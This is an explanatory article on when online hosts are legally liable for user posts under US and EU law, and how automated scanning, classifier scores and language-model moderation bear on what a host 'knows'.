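# Liability of online hosts for user content when automated systems scan every upload

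## How liability came to depend on what a host knows

A host is a service that stores content for its users, such as a social network, video site, online marketplace or cloud drive. When a user posts something illegal, such as a libel or a pirated film, the user is responsible for it, and the law of intermediary liability determines whether the host is responsible too. Much of that law depends on what the host knows. In the European Union, a host is exempt from liability for a user's content as long as it does not know that the content is illegal, and it stays exempt if it removes the content quickly once it does know. US copyright law has a similar rule. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, protects hosts from most other claims regardless of what they know.

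These rules were written on the assumption that nobody at a host reads most of what it stores. Employees still don't, but large hosts now run software over nearly every upload, comparing files with lists of known illegal ones or scoring posts for how likely they are to be fraudulent or hateful. A host may therefore have a record that a post is probably illegal even though no employee has seen it. Courts have had to use legal ideas much older than the software to decide whether the host then "knows" about the post, and whether it is liable for what its software could have found.

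### Publishers and bookshops

The oldest of those ideas comes from the law of defamation, which deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation. A person who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who first made it, so a newspaper that prints a reader's false accusation is liable along with the reader, and courts call it a publisher. Bookshops, libraries and newsstands also pass the accusation on, but they don't choose it. Courts treat them as distributors, who are liable only if they knew of the libel or had reason to know of it.

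In the United States this leniency has constitutional backing. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made a bookseller liable for possessing an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. In the central passage, reproduced in the course readings *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, the Court reasoned that the seller would have to know every book in his shop to be safe, and that it was unreasonable to demand "so near an approach to omniscience." A seller facing such liability would stock only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to the rest. Wilman (2021), in *The EU's system of knowledge-based liability for hosting service providers*, applies the same reasoning to hosts. He argues that the exemption protects users at least as much as companies, because a host that feared liability for everything would delete lawful posts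 along with illegal ones.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

When online services appeared, US courts had to decide which of the two categories they belonged in.

CompuServe sold access to an electronic library with more than 150 forums. Its journalism forum carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville. CompuServe neither wrote the newsletter nor paid for it, had hired a contractor to run the forum, and had no chance to see an issue before its publisher uploaded it. The people behind a rival service, Skuttlebut, sued CompuServe. They said that in April 1990 Rumorville had called Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam" and claimed that one of them had lost his previous job. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe without a trial. The judge compared the company to a library or a newsstand, asked whether it knew or had reason to know of the statements, and found no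 evidence that it did.

The judge reasoned partly that CompuServe could no more examine every publication it carried than any other distributor could. So the legal standard rested partly on what a company was able to check in 1991, which has since changed. The plaintiffs also argued that CompuServe had been warned that people at Skuttlebut might be hacking into Rumorville. The judge called this irrelevant. CompuServe could not have learned from that warning that the newsletter contained accusations of hacking.

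Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself as a service for families. It set content guidelines and engaged "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. The fuller text of the judgment in Computer underground Digest (1995) records that it also ran a program that screened every posting for offensive language. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on Prodigy's financial board, Money Talk, that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy, which replied that users posted 60,000 messages a day and that its staff could not read them all.

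In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York held that Prodigy was a publisher, on two grounds. Prodigy had told the public that it controlled its boards, even likening itself to a newspaper, and it had exercised that control through its screening software and its Board Leaders. Ain did not require the control to be complete, and his finding did not depend on anyone at Prodigy having read the posts about Stratton Oakmont. Screening for offensive language does little to catch false statements about a share offering, but Prodigy's use of software to do it helped make the company answerable for such statements.

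Together, the two rulings create a perverse incentive known as the moderator's dilemma, in which a host that checks content takes on more liability than one that does not. For example, two services might each have users who post ten libels a day. One service checks nothing, and under *Cubby* it is liable for none of the ten until it learns of one or has reason to know of it. The other finds and deletes eight, which does far more for the victims, but under *Stratton Oakmont* it is a publisher and is liable for the two it missed. Deleting nine would still leave it liable for one. To avoid liability as a publisher, it would have to catch all ten or stop checking.

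Justice Ain anticipated the objection, answering that customers who wanted a family service would presumably pay for one and that the revenue could cover the added legal risk. That answer has some force for a subscription business, but CompuServe still avoided the risk for free. He also insisted that he fully agreed with *Cubby*, though the Digital Media Law Project describes his decision as arguably a break from it.

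The ruling was a weak precedent. New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial-level court, and by late October 1995 Stratton Oakmont had agreed to drop its $200 million suit, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The firm also promised not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned. But Congress was already considering the Communications Decency Act, and in 1996 it enacted Section 230 as part of that law. Under Section 230, no host counts as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. In a ruling that Internet Library summarises, a court read those words as also barring distributor liability, so a host's knowledge became irrelevant to such claims.

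Copyright law developed differently. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal court in California thought it "practically impossible" for online services to separate infringing data from the rest. It declined to hold them primarily liable for their users' infringements, though it left room for secondary liability. Wilman traces a line from that case to Section 512(c), the copyright safe harbour that Congress enacted in 1998, and then to the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000. The EU kept the directive's hosting exemption almost unchanged in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022.

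### What it means to know about one post

Suppose a social network user writes that Ms Novak, an accountant, stole €40,000 from a client. No money went missing, and the post is defamatory.

The network has actual knowledge only if it knows both that the post is there and that it is illegal. *The revision of the European framework for the liability and responsibilities* (Gellert and Wolters, 2021), a study for the Dutch economics ministry, takes this test from the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011). A moderator who has read the post but cannot tell whether Ms Novak is a thief knows only that the post is there. This is usually the case with libel, because the wording of a false accusation does not show that it is false.

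Awareness requires less than actual knowledge: the network need only know facts that would make the illegality apparent, even if nobody there has drawn the conclusion. Suppose Ms Novak sends a link to the post and a letter in which the client confirms that no money is missing. A moderator reads both and files them without considering what they show. The test in *eBay* is whether a diligent business that knew those facts should have recognised the illegality. US copyright lawyers call this red-flag knowledge.

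Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who should have known. An English statute of 1996, for example, protected a defendant only if he "did not know, and had no reason to believe" that he was contributing to a defamatory publication. *Godfrey v Demon*, decided under that statute, concerned a single posting that an internet provider left on its server after the victim asked for its removal. The victim claimed damages only for the period after 17 January 1997, when the provider knew that the posting was defamatory. Such a test can also cover a host that has no actual knowledge. If Ms Novak's letter lies unopened in the network's mailbox, nobody there knows what it says, but a court might well find that the network had reason to know.

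Scholars disagree about how much of this the EU rule covers. Wilman treats awareness as a form of constructive knowledge. Gellert and Wolters point out that the words "actual" and "aware" suggest real knowledge. They accept that after *eBay* a host can be liable for what it should have known, but think courts should not presume such knowledge easily. The disagreement matters a good deal once hosts scan their content, because awareness starts from facts the host already has, while constructive knowledge can also start from facts it would have had if it had looked.

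A host has general knowledge if it knows that some of the millions of posts it stores are bound to be libellous, and specific knowledge if it knows about a particular one, such as the post that accuses Ms Novak. Under EU law, general knowledge alone does not remove a host's exemption from liability.

A host is wilfully blind if, for example, a manager strongly suspects that the accusation is false and tells staff not to open Ms Novak's letter so that nobody can later prove what the company knew. Courts that apply the doctrine of wilful blindness treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

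### The European conditions

EdLaw's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces the hosting exemption in Article 6(1) of the DSA. A host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request if it meets either of two conditions:

- (a) it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content and, where someone claims damages, is also unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent; or
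- (b) once it gains such knowledge or awareness, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it.

The host's awareness is therefore enough for Ms Novak's compensation claim to overcome the exemption, while a prosecutor would need to show that the host had actual knowledge. Article 6 sets no deadline in hours or days for the host to act. Gellert and Wolters argue that the earlier the law deems a host to know, the more time it should have to act.

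A host that fails both conditions is not automatically liable. According to the preamble in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the exemption defines only when a host cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. A court would still have to find the network liable for the post under, for example, Dutch libel law. A court can order even an exempt host to take a post down.

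Hosts gain most of their knowledge through complaints, and the DSA requires every host to give people an electronic way to report specific items. Under Article 16(3), a notice creates actual knowledge or awareness of the item it concerns if a diligent host could see from it that the item is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A message from Ms Novak that reads "this is a lie" would probably fall short. It might well be enough if it included the exact address of the post and the client's letter. Article 16(6) allows hosts to process notices by automated means, provided they tell the person who complained. It seems to follow that a notice can create knowledge even if only a machine has processed it, since the test is what a diligent host could have seen in it.

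No matching rule covers the host's own scans. The preamble confirms that a host can gain knowledge through its own investigations, but says that indexing uploads, offering a search function or recommending posts is not enough to give it specific knowledge. While the DSA was still a proposal, Gellert and Wolters wrote that it could clarify whether actual knowledge always requires a human being. The final text of Articles 6 and 16 leaves that open.

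A milder version of the moderator's dilemma remains in this system. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it carries out voluntary checks diligently and in good faith. But it must act on any knowledge it gains from those checks, which it would not have had if it had never looked.

US law has no single counterpart to Article 6. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) contrasts the European knowledge standard with Section 230 immunity, which does not cover federal criminal law or certain intellectual property and sex trafficking claims. Separate statutes address copyright and child sexual abuse material.

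| Law | What the host must know | What then exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 6 | That specific content is illegal or, for damages, facts that make this apparent | Failing to remove the content quickly |
| Section 230 | Nothing; knowledge makes no difference | Only claims outside the statute |
| US copyright safe harbour, Section 512(c) | That specific material infringes, or facts that make this apparent; a valid notice also counts | Failing to remove the material quickly |
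| US child-abuse reporting law, Section 2258A | Facts showing an apparent child sexual abuse offence | Knowingly and wilfully failing to report it |

### Four possible answers

Suppose the network's software scans the post about Ms Novak, scores it as probably unlawful and records a flag that no employee ever opens. In the 1990s the host's excuse would have been that nobody can check everything. Wilman finds this no longer entirely convincing for the largest hosts, though he notes that about 85% of the EU's more than 10,000 hosting providers are small or very small firms without comparable tools. Courts could treat the unopened flag in at least four ways.

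- Only a human's knowledge counts. Gellert and Wolters report this as the position in German law, and on this view the network does not know about the post. The weakness is that a host could stay ignorant by employing too few people to look at flags. Gellert and Wolters would therefore at least oblige hosts to process any sufficiently specific notification.
- A flag counts. The network has known about the post since the software recorded the flag. A great deal then depends on how often flags are right, and a cautious host would delete everything its software marks.
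- The ability to detect counts. The network would be liable even if it had never run the software, because it could have. This is constructive knowledge at its widest, and it sits badly with Article 8 of the DSA, which forbids any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store.
- Another test, such as control, replaces knowledge. A host that screens, ranks or promotes posts would answer for them whatever it knew, which is roughly how Prodigy lost. EU law has kept something of the idea, since a host forfeits the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it "knowledge of, or control over" the content.

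## What an automated scan tells a host

How much a host learns from a flag that no one has reviewed depends on the software that produced it. Large hosts mostly rely on hash matching, which finds copies of known files, and on classifiers, which estimate how likely an item is to belong to a given category. A newer method is to give each post and a written policy to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

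### Matches, scores and labels

In hash matching, a person at a child-protection organisation, a film studio or the host itself first examines a file, decides that it should not circulate, and adds its hash to a list. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from the file. When a user uploads something, the host's software computes the upload's hash and records a match if that hash is on the list.

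The simplest hashes catch only exact copies, because changing one pixel of a picture produces a different string. Hosts therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are computed from the picture's visible pattern, so a resized or compressed copy gets a similar string. The software counts how many digits differ between two hashes and reports a match if the number is below a set limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but occasionally matches an unrelated picture.

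A match identifies the file, but the host relies on whoever made the list to judge whether the file is illegal. That is usually enough for child sexual abuse images, which are lawful in hardly any context, although US courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a matched file that nobody at the host has viewed. But someone who uploads a film may have a licence, and a news programme may lawfully show part of a terrorist video. Hash matching also misses anything new, such as the post about Ms Novak, which someone wrote this morning.

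A classifier can assess posts that nobody has seen before. Its developers collect thousands of posts that people have already labeled, for example as harassment or not, and adjust the program until its answers mostly match those labels. The program gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. The host chooses a threshold, and the software records a flag for any post that scores above it. A host may set several thresholds, so that the software automatically removes a post scoring 0.95 but sends one scoring 0.6 to a moderator's queue. Meta's threshold for banning advertisers as fraudulent, for instance, was 95%.

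A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a post is illegal only if about eighty in every hundred posts with that score belong to the category, and the category coincides with illegality. Many classifiers are overconfident or underconfident, and hosts often train them on their own rules instead of the law. "Ms Novak is a disgusting liar" might score high for harassment even though a court could treat it as lawful opinion. The defamatory statement "Ms Novak took €40,000 from a client's account" might score low because it contains no rude words.

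Without context, automated systems wrongly remove some posts and fail to catch others. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) describes systems that removed posts by drag queens after misclassifying their phrases, and extremists who get past such systems by writing "88" for "Heil Hitler".

A language model can work from a description of the rule. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) reproduces an instruction that gives the model the role of an expert in insult and defamation under Sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. The model is instructed to apply the standard of criminal law rather than anyone's feelings, and to answer only TRUE or FALSE.

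A host can also ask the model for reasons. The record then looks much like a moderator's note, saying for example that the post names a person and accuses her of a crime without offering evidence. A court might find this harder to dismiss than a number alone. But the reasons are also generated text, and they may not explain why the model chose the label. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) had models look for undisclosed advertising and justify their answers in legal terms. It concluded that the models may have been recognising the usual signs of an advertisement rather than applying the law.

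### What hosts report

Some of these records become public. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a host that removes or restricts a post must give the user its reasons. Online platforms must also send a copy of those reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's database. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the form for these submissions has had 35 fields since July 2025. A platform must describe the facts it relied on and state whether software detected the item and whether software made the decision. Article 17 does not require it to disclose a score.

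*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 131 million statements that the largest platforms filed over ten days in November 2023, two months after the database opened. TikTok, Google Shopping, Google Maps and AliExpress reported fully automated decisions in most or all cases, while X, LinkedIn and Booking.com reported none. X also reported no automated detection. Google Shopping filed 52% of the statements and TikTok another 17%, so an overall average would mostly reflect those two. The figures are now three years old, and hosts may have automated much more since.

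For liability, the more relevant figure is that platforms justified 99.8% of these decisions by their own terms of service and only 0.2% by illegality. Many of the posts may well have been illegal too. A host that cites its terms can apply one rule in every country without deciding, or putting on record, that a post broke the law. The categories on the form don't establish whether a post was illegal either. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared them with platforms' written rules and found that the two partly cover different subjects, which may explain some of the heavy use of catch-all categories.

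The database also covers only posts a host has acted on. If a classifier flags the post about Ms Novak but the network leaves it online, the network issues no statement of reasons, and the flag exists only in the network's own logs.

### A million flags a day

Even a good classifier produces many wrong flags when illegal items are rare. Suppose a host receives 100 million uploads a day, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are illegal. Two measures describe how well its classifier does. Recall is the share of illegal items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are illegal:

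Precision = illegal items flagged ÷ all items flagged

At a loose threshold, the classifier catches 95% of the 100,000 illegal items and wrongly flags 1% of the 99.9 million lawful ones. That makes 95,000 correct flags and 999,000 wrong ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. At a stricter threshold, it wrongly flags just 0.01% of lawful items but catches only 60% of illegal ones. About 86% of its flags are then correct, but the host misses 40,000 illegal items instead of 5,000.

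| Items flagged | Illegal | Lawful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the loose threshold | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| At the strict threshold | 60,000 | 9,990 | 86% |
| At the loose threshold only | 35,000 | 989,010 | 3% |

The bottom row is the difficult case legally. An item picked at random from that group has a 3.4% chance of being illegal. That is 34 times the rate among uploads in general, but it hardly makes the illegality "apparent", as EU law requires for awareness. Yet the host knows more than the general fact that some of its content must be illegal. It has a list of 1,024,010 particular items and, if its staff have checked a sample, a fair idea that about 35,000 of them are illegal. The law distinguishes general from specific knowledge, and what the host has here is not clearly either.

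The host could identify the illegal items by reviewing everything the scan flags. At 30 seconds an item, this would take about 8,500 hours a day, the work of nearly 1,070 moderators. They would find one illegal item for every 29 they reviewed, so finding each one would take about 15 minutes. Many people would expect a large company to do this for videos of child abuse, but far fewer would expect it for insults.

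The 3.4% is also an average. An item just below the strict threshold may be more likely illegal than not, while one near the bottom of the range is almost certainly lawful. A court that treated flags as knowledge would have to decide how high a score must be to count. If it accepted the host's own threshold, the host could cut the number of items it "knew" about from 1,094,000 to 69,990 by changing one setting, with no change in the logged scores. If every flag at the loose threshold counted, a cautious host would delete 999,000 lawful items a day to remove 95,000 illegal ones.

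### Asking a model about the law

A host could ask a language model whether a post is illegal, as well as whether it breaks the host's own policies. Several groups of researchers have tried this with German criminal law.

Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, gave four freely downloadable models 3,263 German tweets and asked which were criminal insults or defamation. Human annotators had marked about 13% as criminal. The best model found 74% of those, but only 44.5% of the tweets it flagged were criminal. At their best settings, the four models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets. A small model that the researchers trained specially for the task was right about 70% of the tweets it flagged, but it found only 43% of the criminal ones.

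OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse than a simple word-matching program when the prompt gave only the titles of the offences, but it roughly equalled the best of the four when the prompts took it through the legal test in six steps. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates may already be out of date.

However, a better model would not help with the post about Ms Novak, because the proof is in the client's accounts and the model is given only the post. The six steps separate opinions from factual claims and go no further with factual claims, because a court would need evidence of whether they are true. The task allowed no "undecided" answer, so Gnadt and colleagues resolved undecided cases as "not punishable". An accusation that an accountant stole €40,000 would therefore be labelled "not punishable" even if it were false.

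Precision falls further when illegal content is rare. The published figures imply that the best model wrongly flagged about 14% of the lawful tweets. If a host received 100 million uploads a day and 0.1% were illegal, the model would flag about 14 million items a day to find 74,000 illegal ones, a precision of about 0.5%. A host would probably do better than that because real traffic includes many items, such as holiday photographs, that are easier to clear than angry tweets, but its precision would still be far below 44.5%.

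*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, on Section 130(1) of the same code, which covers incitement to hatred. It used posts on which two lay annotators agreed. With a short instruction, the models found 89% to 100% of the illegal posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were illegal. Adding the statute and detailed definitions raised that share to only 49% for the best model. The paper attributes the false flags to "scope drift", in which a model treats offensive content as illegal. Most of the models flagged Holocaust denial, sometimes at a mere mention, although a different subsection covers it.

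Precision improved greatly when von Cossel broke the offence into separate yes-or-no questions and used an ordinary program to combine the answers. Three of the six models reached a precision of 80% to 86% and found 82% to 89% of the illegal posts, but GPT-5 mini found only 14% of them. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which shares its name with the method, so independent tests would be welcome. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, the best precision was 62%, but only nine of those posts were illegal, so a single mistake noticeably changes the result.

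*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025), an earlier experiment with older models, also offers evidence of scope drift. It compared models' judgments of 150 posts with lawyers', using a scale on which 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model Command R+ agreed with the lawyers at 0.32 when asked whether posts violated Section 130, at 0.52 when asked about Section 123, which concerns trespass, and at 0.41 when asked about Section 1000, which does not exist. The model seems to have been judging how hateful the posts were, whatever law the prompt named. A label reading "violates Section 130" would therefore have given the host little reason to think that the model had applied Section 130.

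The trade-off between missed items and false alarms also appears outside German law. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models on harmful content in general and found that those with fewer false alarms tended to miss more. One model wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that some models did well on standard tests but made many errors on individual criteria, which overall accuracy can hide.

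A human reviewer may not correct these errors either. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a mock social network, and gave some of them an AI assistant that was wrong about one of the two illegal posts they saw. People who received a single suggestion with a reason coped worse with the wrong advice than people who saw arguments for and against several legal provisions. The participants were ordinary users, and trained moderators might be more sceptical. But a moderator who approves a model's label in a few seconds may know little about the post beyond the model's output.

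### When a program's output is the company's knowledge

Even if a flag is right and the reasons for it are sound, a court still has to decide whether the company knows the information in it. Companies have no minds, so the law needs rules about whose knowledge counts as theirs, and courts have traditionally looked for a person who had the knowledge.

In the United States, *respondeat superior* defines a company's mental state through that of its employees, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* explains. English criminal law was narrower and required the mental state of someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* describes how this test defeated a prosecution of Barclays. Board committees held the power to approve the deal in question, so even the chief executive did not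 qualify. Since 29 June 2026, an offence by a senior manager acting within their authority has also been the company's offence, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Knowledge Collection* (2026). But if nobody opens a flag, it gives no manager or employee any knowledge that could be attributed to the company.

In *Productivity Partners*, some judges of Australia's High Court looked beyond individuals to work out what a company intends or knows. They reasoned that a company's procedures can reveal its intentions, and one of them thought that its knowledge could be implicit in a system.

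The fullest judicial discussion of what a program's owner knows comes from a cryptocurrency dispute. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore, where B2C2 traded through software that B2C2's director, Mr Boonen, had designed. If the software lacked market data, it offered ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange without normal offers. Quoine's system then forced two customers who had traded with borrowed money to buy ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

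In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 had known about. Two programs had made the trades, and no human knew about them at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal held by a majority that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's. It asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he wrote the fallback price that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, so Quoine lost.

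If a court took the same approach to a host, it would ask what the people behind the scanner knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal did not require foresight of the particular mistake, so an engineer who built a fraud classifier two years ago would not need to have known about an advertisement that appeared this morning. Knowing of a type of mistake was enough, and the judges also counted what the programmer, or whoever ran the program, learned before the contract was made. A manager who has read an audit showing that 86% of the strict flags are right, and lets them pile up unread, has roughly that kind of knowledge. She knows that most of the flagged posts are illegal, but the record of which posts were flagged is in the log. To find specific knowledge, a court would have to combine what she knows with what the log records, which the court in *Quoine* did not need to do.

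*Quoine* is a contract case and does not bind European or American courts. Its majority confined the reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer specified. Moderation models can be consistent, and repeated runs in *Safety-Flag* gave almost identical decisions. But no programmer specified their outputs, such as a score of 0.8 for a particular phrase. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British group of legal experts, now similarly describes AI as unpredictable, opaque and hard for its user to control.

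Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Anyone would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he did not think that using computers should change the result, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". Applied to hosting, his test would treat a host as knowing whatever a moderator would have noticed immediately on opening a post. That would cover an advertisement that promises to double your money by Friday, but not the post about Ms Novak, since reading it does not reveal that it is false. The problem is that the test does not require a flag, so it would bring hosts close to liability for every obviously illegal item on their servers, scanned or not.

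Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the rule about whose knowledge counts. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he argues that the law should treat algorithms as part of a company's mind. He bases this on the extended-mind thesis in philosophy, which holds that a mind can include tools outside the brain, such as a calculator or a card index, if they help enough with thinking. Otherwise, he warns, companies could escape liability by moving decisions from employees to software. Under his parity rule, a company that uses algorithms in place of employees should be treated as having the same mental states as one that does the same things with employees (Diamantis, 2019).

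This is a proposal for reform, and it fits content moderation well because scanners do work that moderators would otherwise do. If a moderator had read the post about Ms Novak and noted that it was probably illegal, few courts would let the network deny knowing about it just because the moderator's manager never opened the note. But under parity, the company is treated as knowing only what the employee would have known. A moderator who thought an item had a 3% chance of being illegal would not know that it was illegal, and on this argument neither would a host whose classifier gave it that score. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to make such comparisons measurable, with metrics for corporate knowledge that could serve as evidence in court.

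It is less clear whether an unread flag belongs to the company's mind, because the thesis covers tools that assist thought, and a log that no person or program consults does not do that. If the host's own systems use the score, for instance to show the post to fewer people, the company has already acted on the information, so it is much harder to argue that the company never had it.

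## Section 230: immunity whatever the host knows

In the United States, a court hearing a claim about the post that accuses Ms Novak would rarely need to decide whether an unread flag counts as knowledge. If a moderator read her letter, agreed that the accusation was false and left the post up, the network would lose its exemption in the EU. Under the prevailing reading of Section 230, it would still owe her nothing, and she could sue only the person who wrote the post.

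### The text and its exceptions

Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, and its two main protections are in subsection (c). Paragraph (c)(1) covers anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service", and forbids courts to treat them as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The first term is broad enough to cover every kind of host, and an information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A host that helps write an illegal post can therefore lose its protection for that post.

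Under paragraph (c)(2), a host is not liable for restricting access in good faith to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The paragraph also covers companies that supply filtering tools to others. Neither (c)(1) nor (c)(2) refers to what the host knows.

Section 230 leaves some other laws untouched:

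- federal criminal law, including the statutes on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children;
- intellectual property law, which is why copyright has its own rules about knowledge;
- the federal statute on the privacy of electronic communications, and similar state laws;
- since 2018, certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

States may otherwise enforce only laws consistent with Section 230. This matters because libel, negligence and most consumer claims arise under state law.

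### Zeran and the T-shirt advertisements

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted a hoax advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post listed "Ken" as the contact, with the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had no part in the hoax. He could not change the number because he used it for the business he ran from home.

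Zeran called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction. Over the next few days, more advertisements appeared, which also offered bumper stickers and key chains. By 30 April, he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the first post on air and urged listeners to call. Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to retract them and failing to screen for new ones.

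In *Zeran v. America Online*, Zeran accepted that Section 230 stopped him from treating AOL as a publisher. He argued that AOL could still be liable as a distributor, because the statute does not mention distributors and he had told AOL about the libel himself. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Wilkinson's textual reason was that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability". Nobody can be liable for defamation without publishing something, and failing to remove another person's statement can count as publishing. So a distributor is a publisher held to a more lenient standard. He added that a complaint pushes a host further into the publisher's role, because the host must then decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post.

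He also argued that liability on notice would defeat the purposes of the statute:

- Every complaint would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment and an editorial decision. A newspaper might manage that, but the number of posts would make it an "impossible burden" for an online service.
- A host would be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would tend to remove whatever people complained about.
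- Checking posts would bring more libels to the host's attention and so create more liability, which would discourage hosts from checking at all.
- Anyone who disliked a post could lay the ground for a lawsuit at no cost by sending a complaint.

Finally, Zeran argued that courts should presume a statute leaves the common law unchanged unless Congress addresses it directly. Wilkinson answered that Congress had done so by choosing the word "publisher".

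### Do the reasons survive automated reading?

Services can now screen each of their millions of postings, which Wilkinson wrote would be impossible. But his argument about complaints concerned judging a post, which is harder to automate than reading it, as the accusation against Ms Novak shows.

Zeran's own case required much less judgment. An AOL employee had already agreed to remove the first advertisement, and the later ones repeated the same telephone number, so a simple text search could have found them, even in 1995. The burden is heaviest for new accusations whose truth is in dispute, and a legislature could exempt only those. The DSA's diligent-host test for notices does something similar. Large hosts operate under that rule in Europe, so "impossible" now looks too strong a word for the burden.

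The argument about excessive removal has held up better. Suppose losing a libel case costs a host $50,000 and an ordinary post earns it one cent. After a complaint, leaving the post up loses money on average if the chance of losing such a case exceeds one in five million. No classifier could show that the risk from an accusation of theft is that low. A host that deleted everything would lose its users, which limits the effect, but hardly anyone would notice one deleted post about an accountant. Free complaints have also become a bigger problem, because a language model can write thousands of them, each with plausible legal reasons.

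The claim that liability would discourage checking is harder to assess. Automation strengthens it in one way. If every flag counted as notice, the classifier in the earlier example would give its host more than a million notices a day at the loose threshold, and the host could avoid them all by switching the software off. Yet hosts in Europe have been subject to a knowledge-based rule for more than twenty years, and the largest still scan. They have commercial reasons to, since advertisers and users dislike abuse and fraud. The rule may instead affect what hosts write down, which could help explain why they so rarely cite illegality when they remove posts.

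A statute could make hosts liable after a sufficiently clear complaint from outside while disregarding what their own scans find, a compromise that *Zeran* did not consider. Hosts would then have no reason to stop scanning, but the network could ignore a correct flag on the post about Ms Novak until she found the post herself and complained.

None of this would allow a lower court bound by *Zeran* to depart from it. The decision's textual reason does not depend on technology, and its practical reasons were Wilkinson's account of what Congress wanted in 1996.

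### The case for distributor liability

As early as 1998, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objected that Wilkinson had found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a provision that Congress had written to encourage screening. That aim does have some basis in the statute, whose findings praise the internet as a forum for diverse political discourse. Critics have a better argument about the word "publisher".

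Justice Clarence Thomas (2020) made this argument most prominently, in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*. He would read Section 230(c)(1) as protecting a host that unknowingly leaves illegal content up, and (c)(2) as protecting one that takes content down in good faith. Neither provision would protect a host that knows a post is illegal and keeps distributing it. He acknowledged that some legal writers call distributors "secondary publishers", but gave three reasons to doubt that Congress saw them that way.

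One of Thomas's arguments is that the same Act made it a crime to "knowingly" display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it. He thought it odd that Congress would create distributor liability explicitly in one section and abolish it by implication in another. This is probably his weakest argument, because Section 230 expressly preserves enforcement of that crime. A defender of *Zeran* could say that Congress included the exception because (c)(1) would otherwise have covered knowing distributors.

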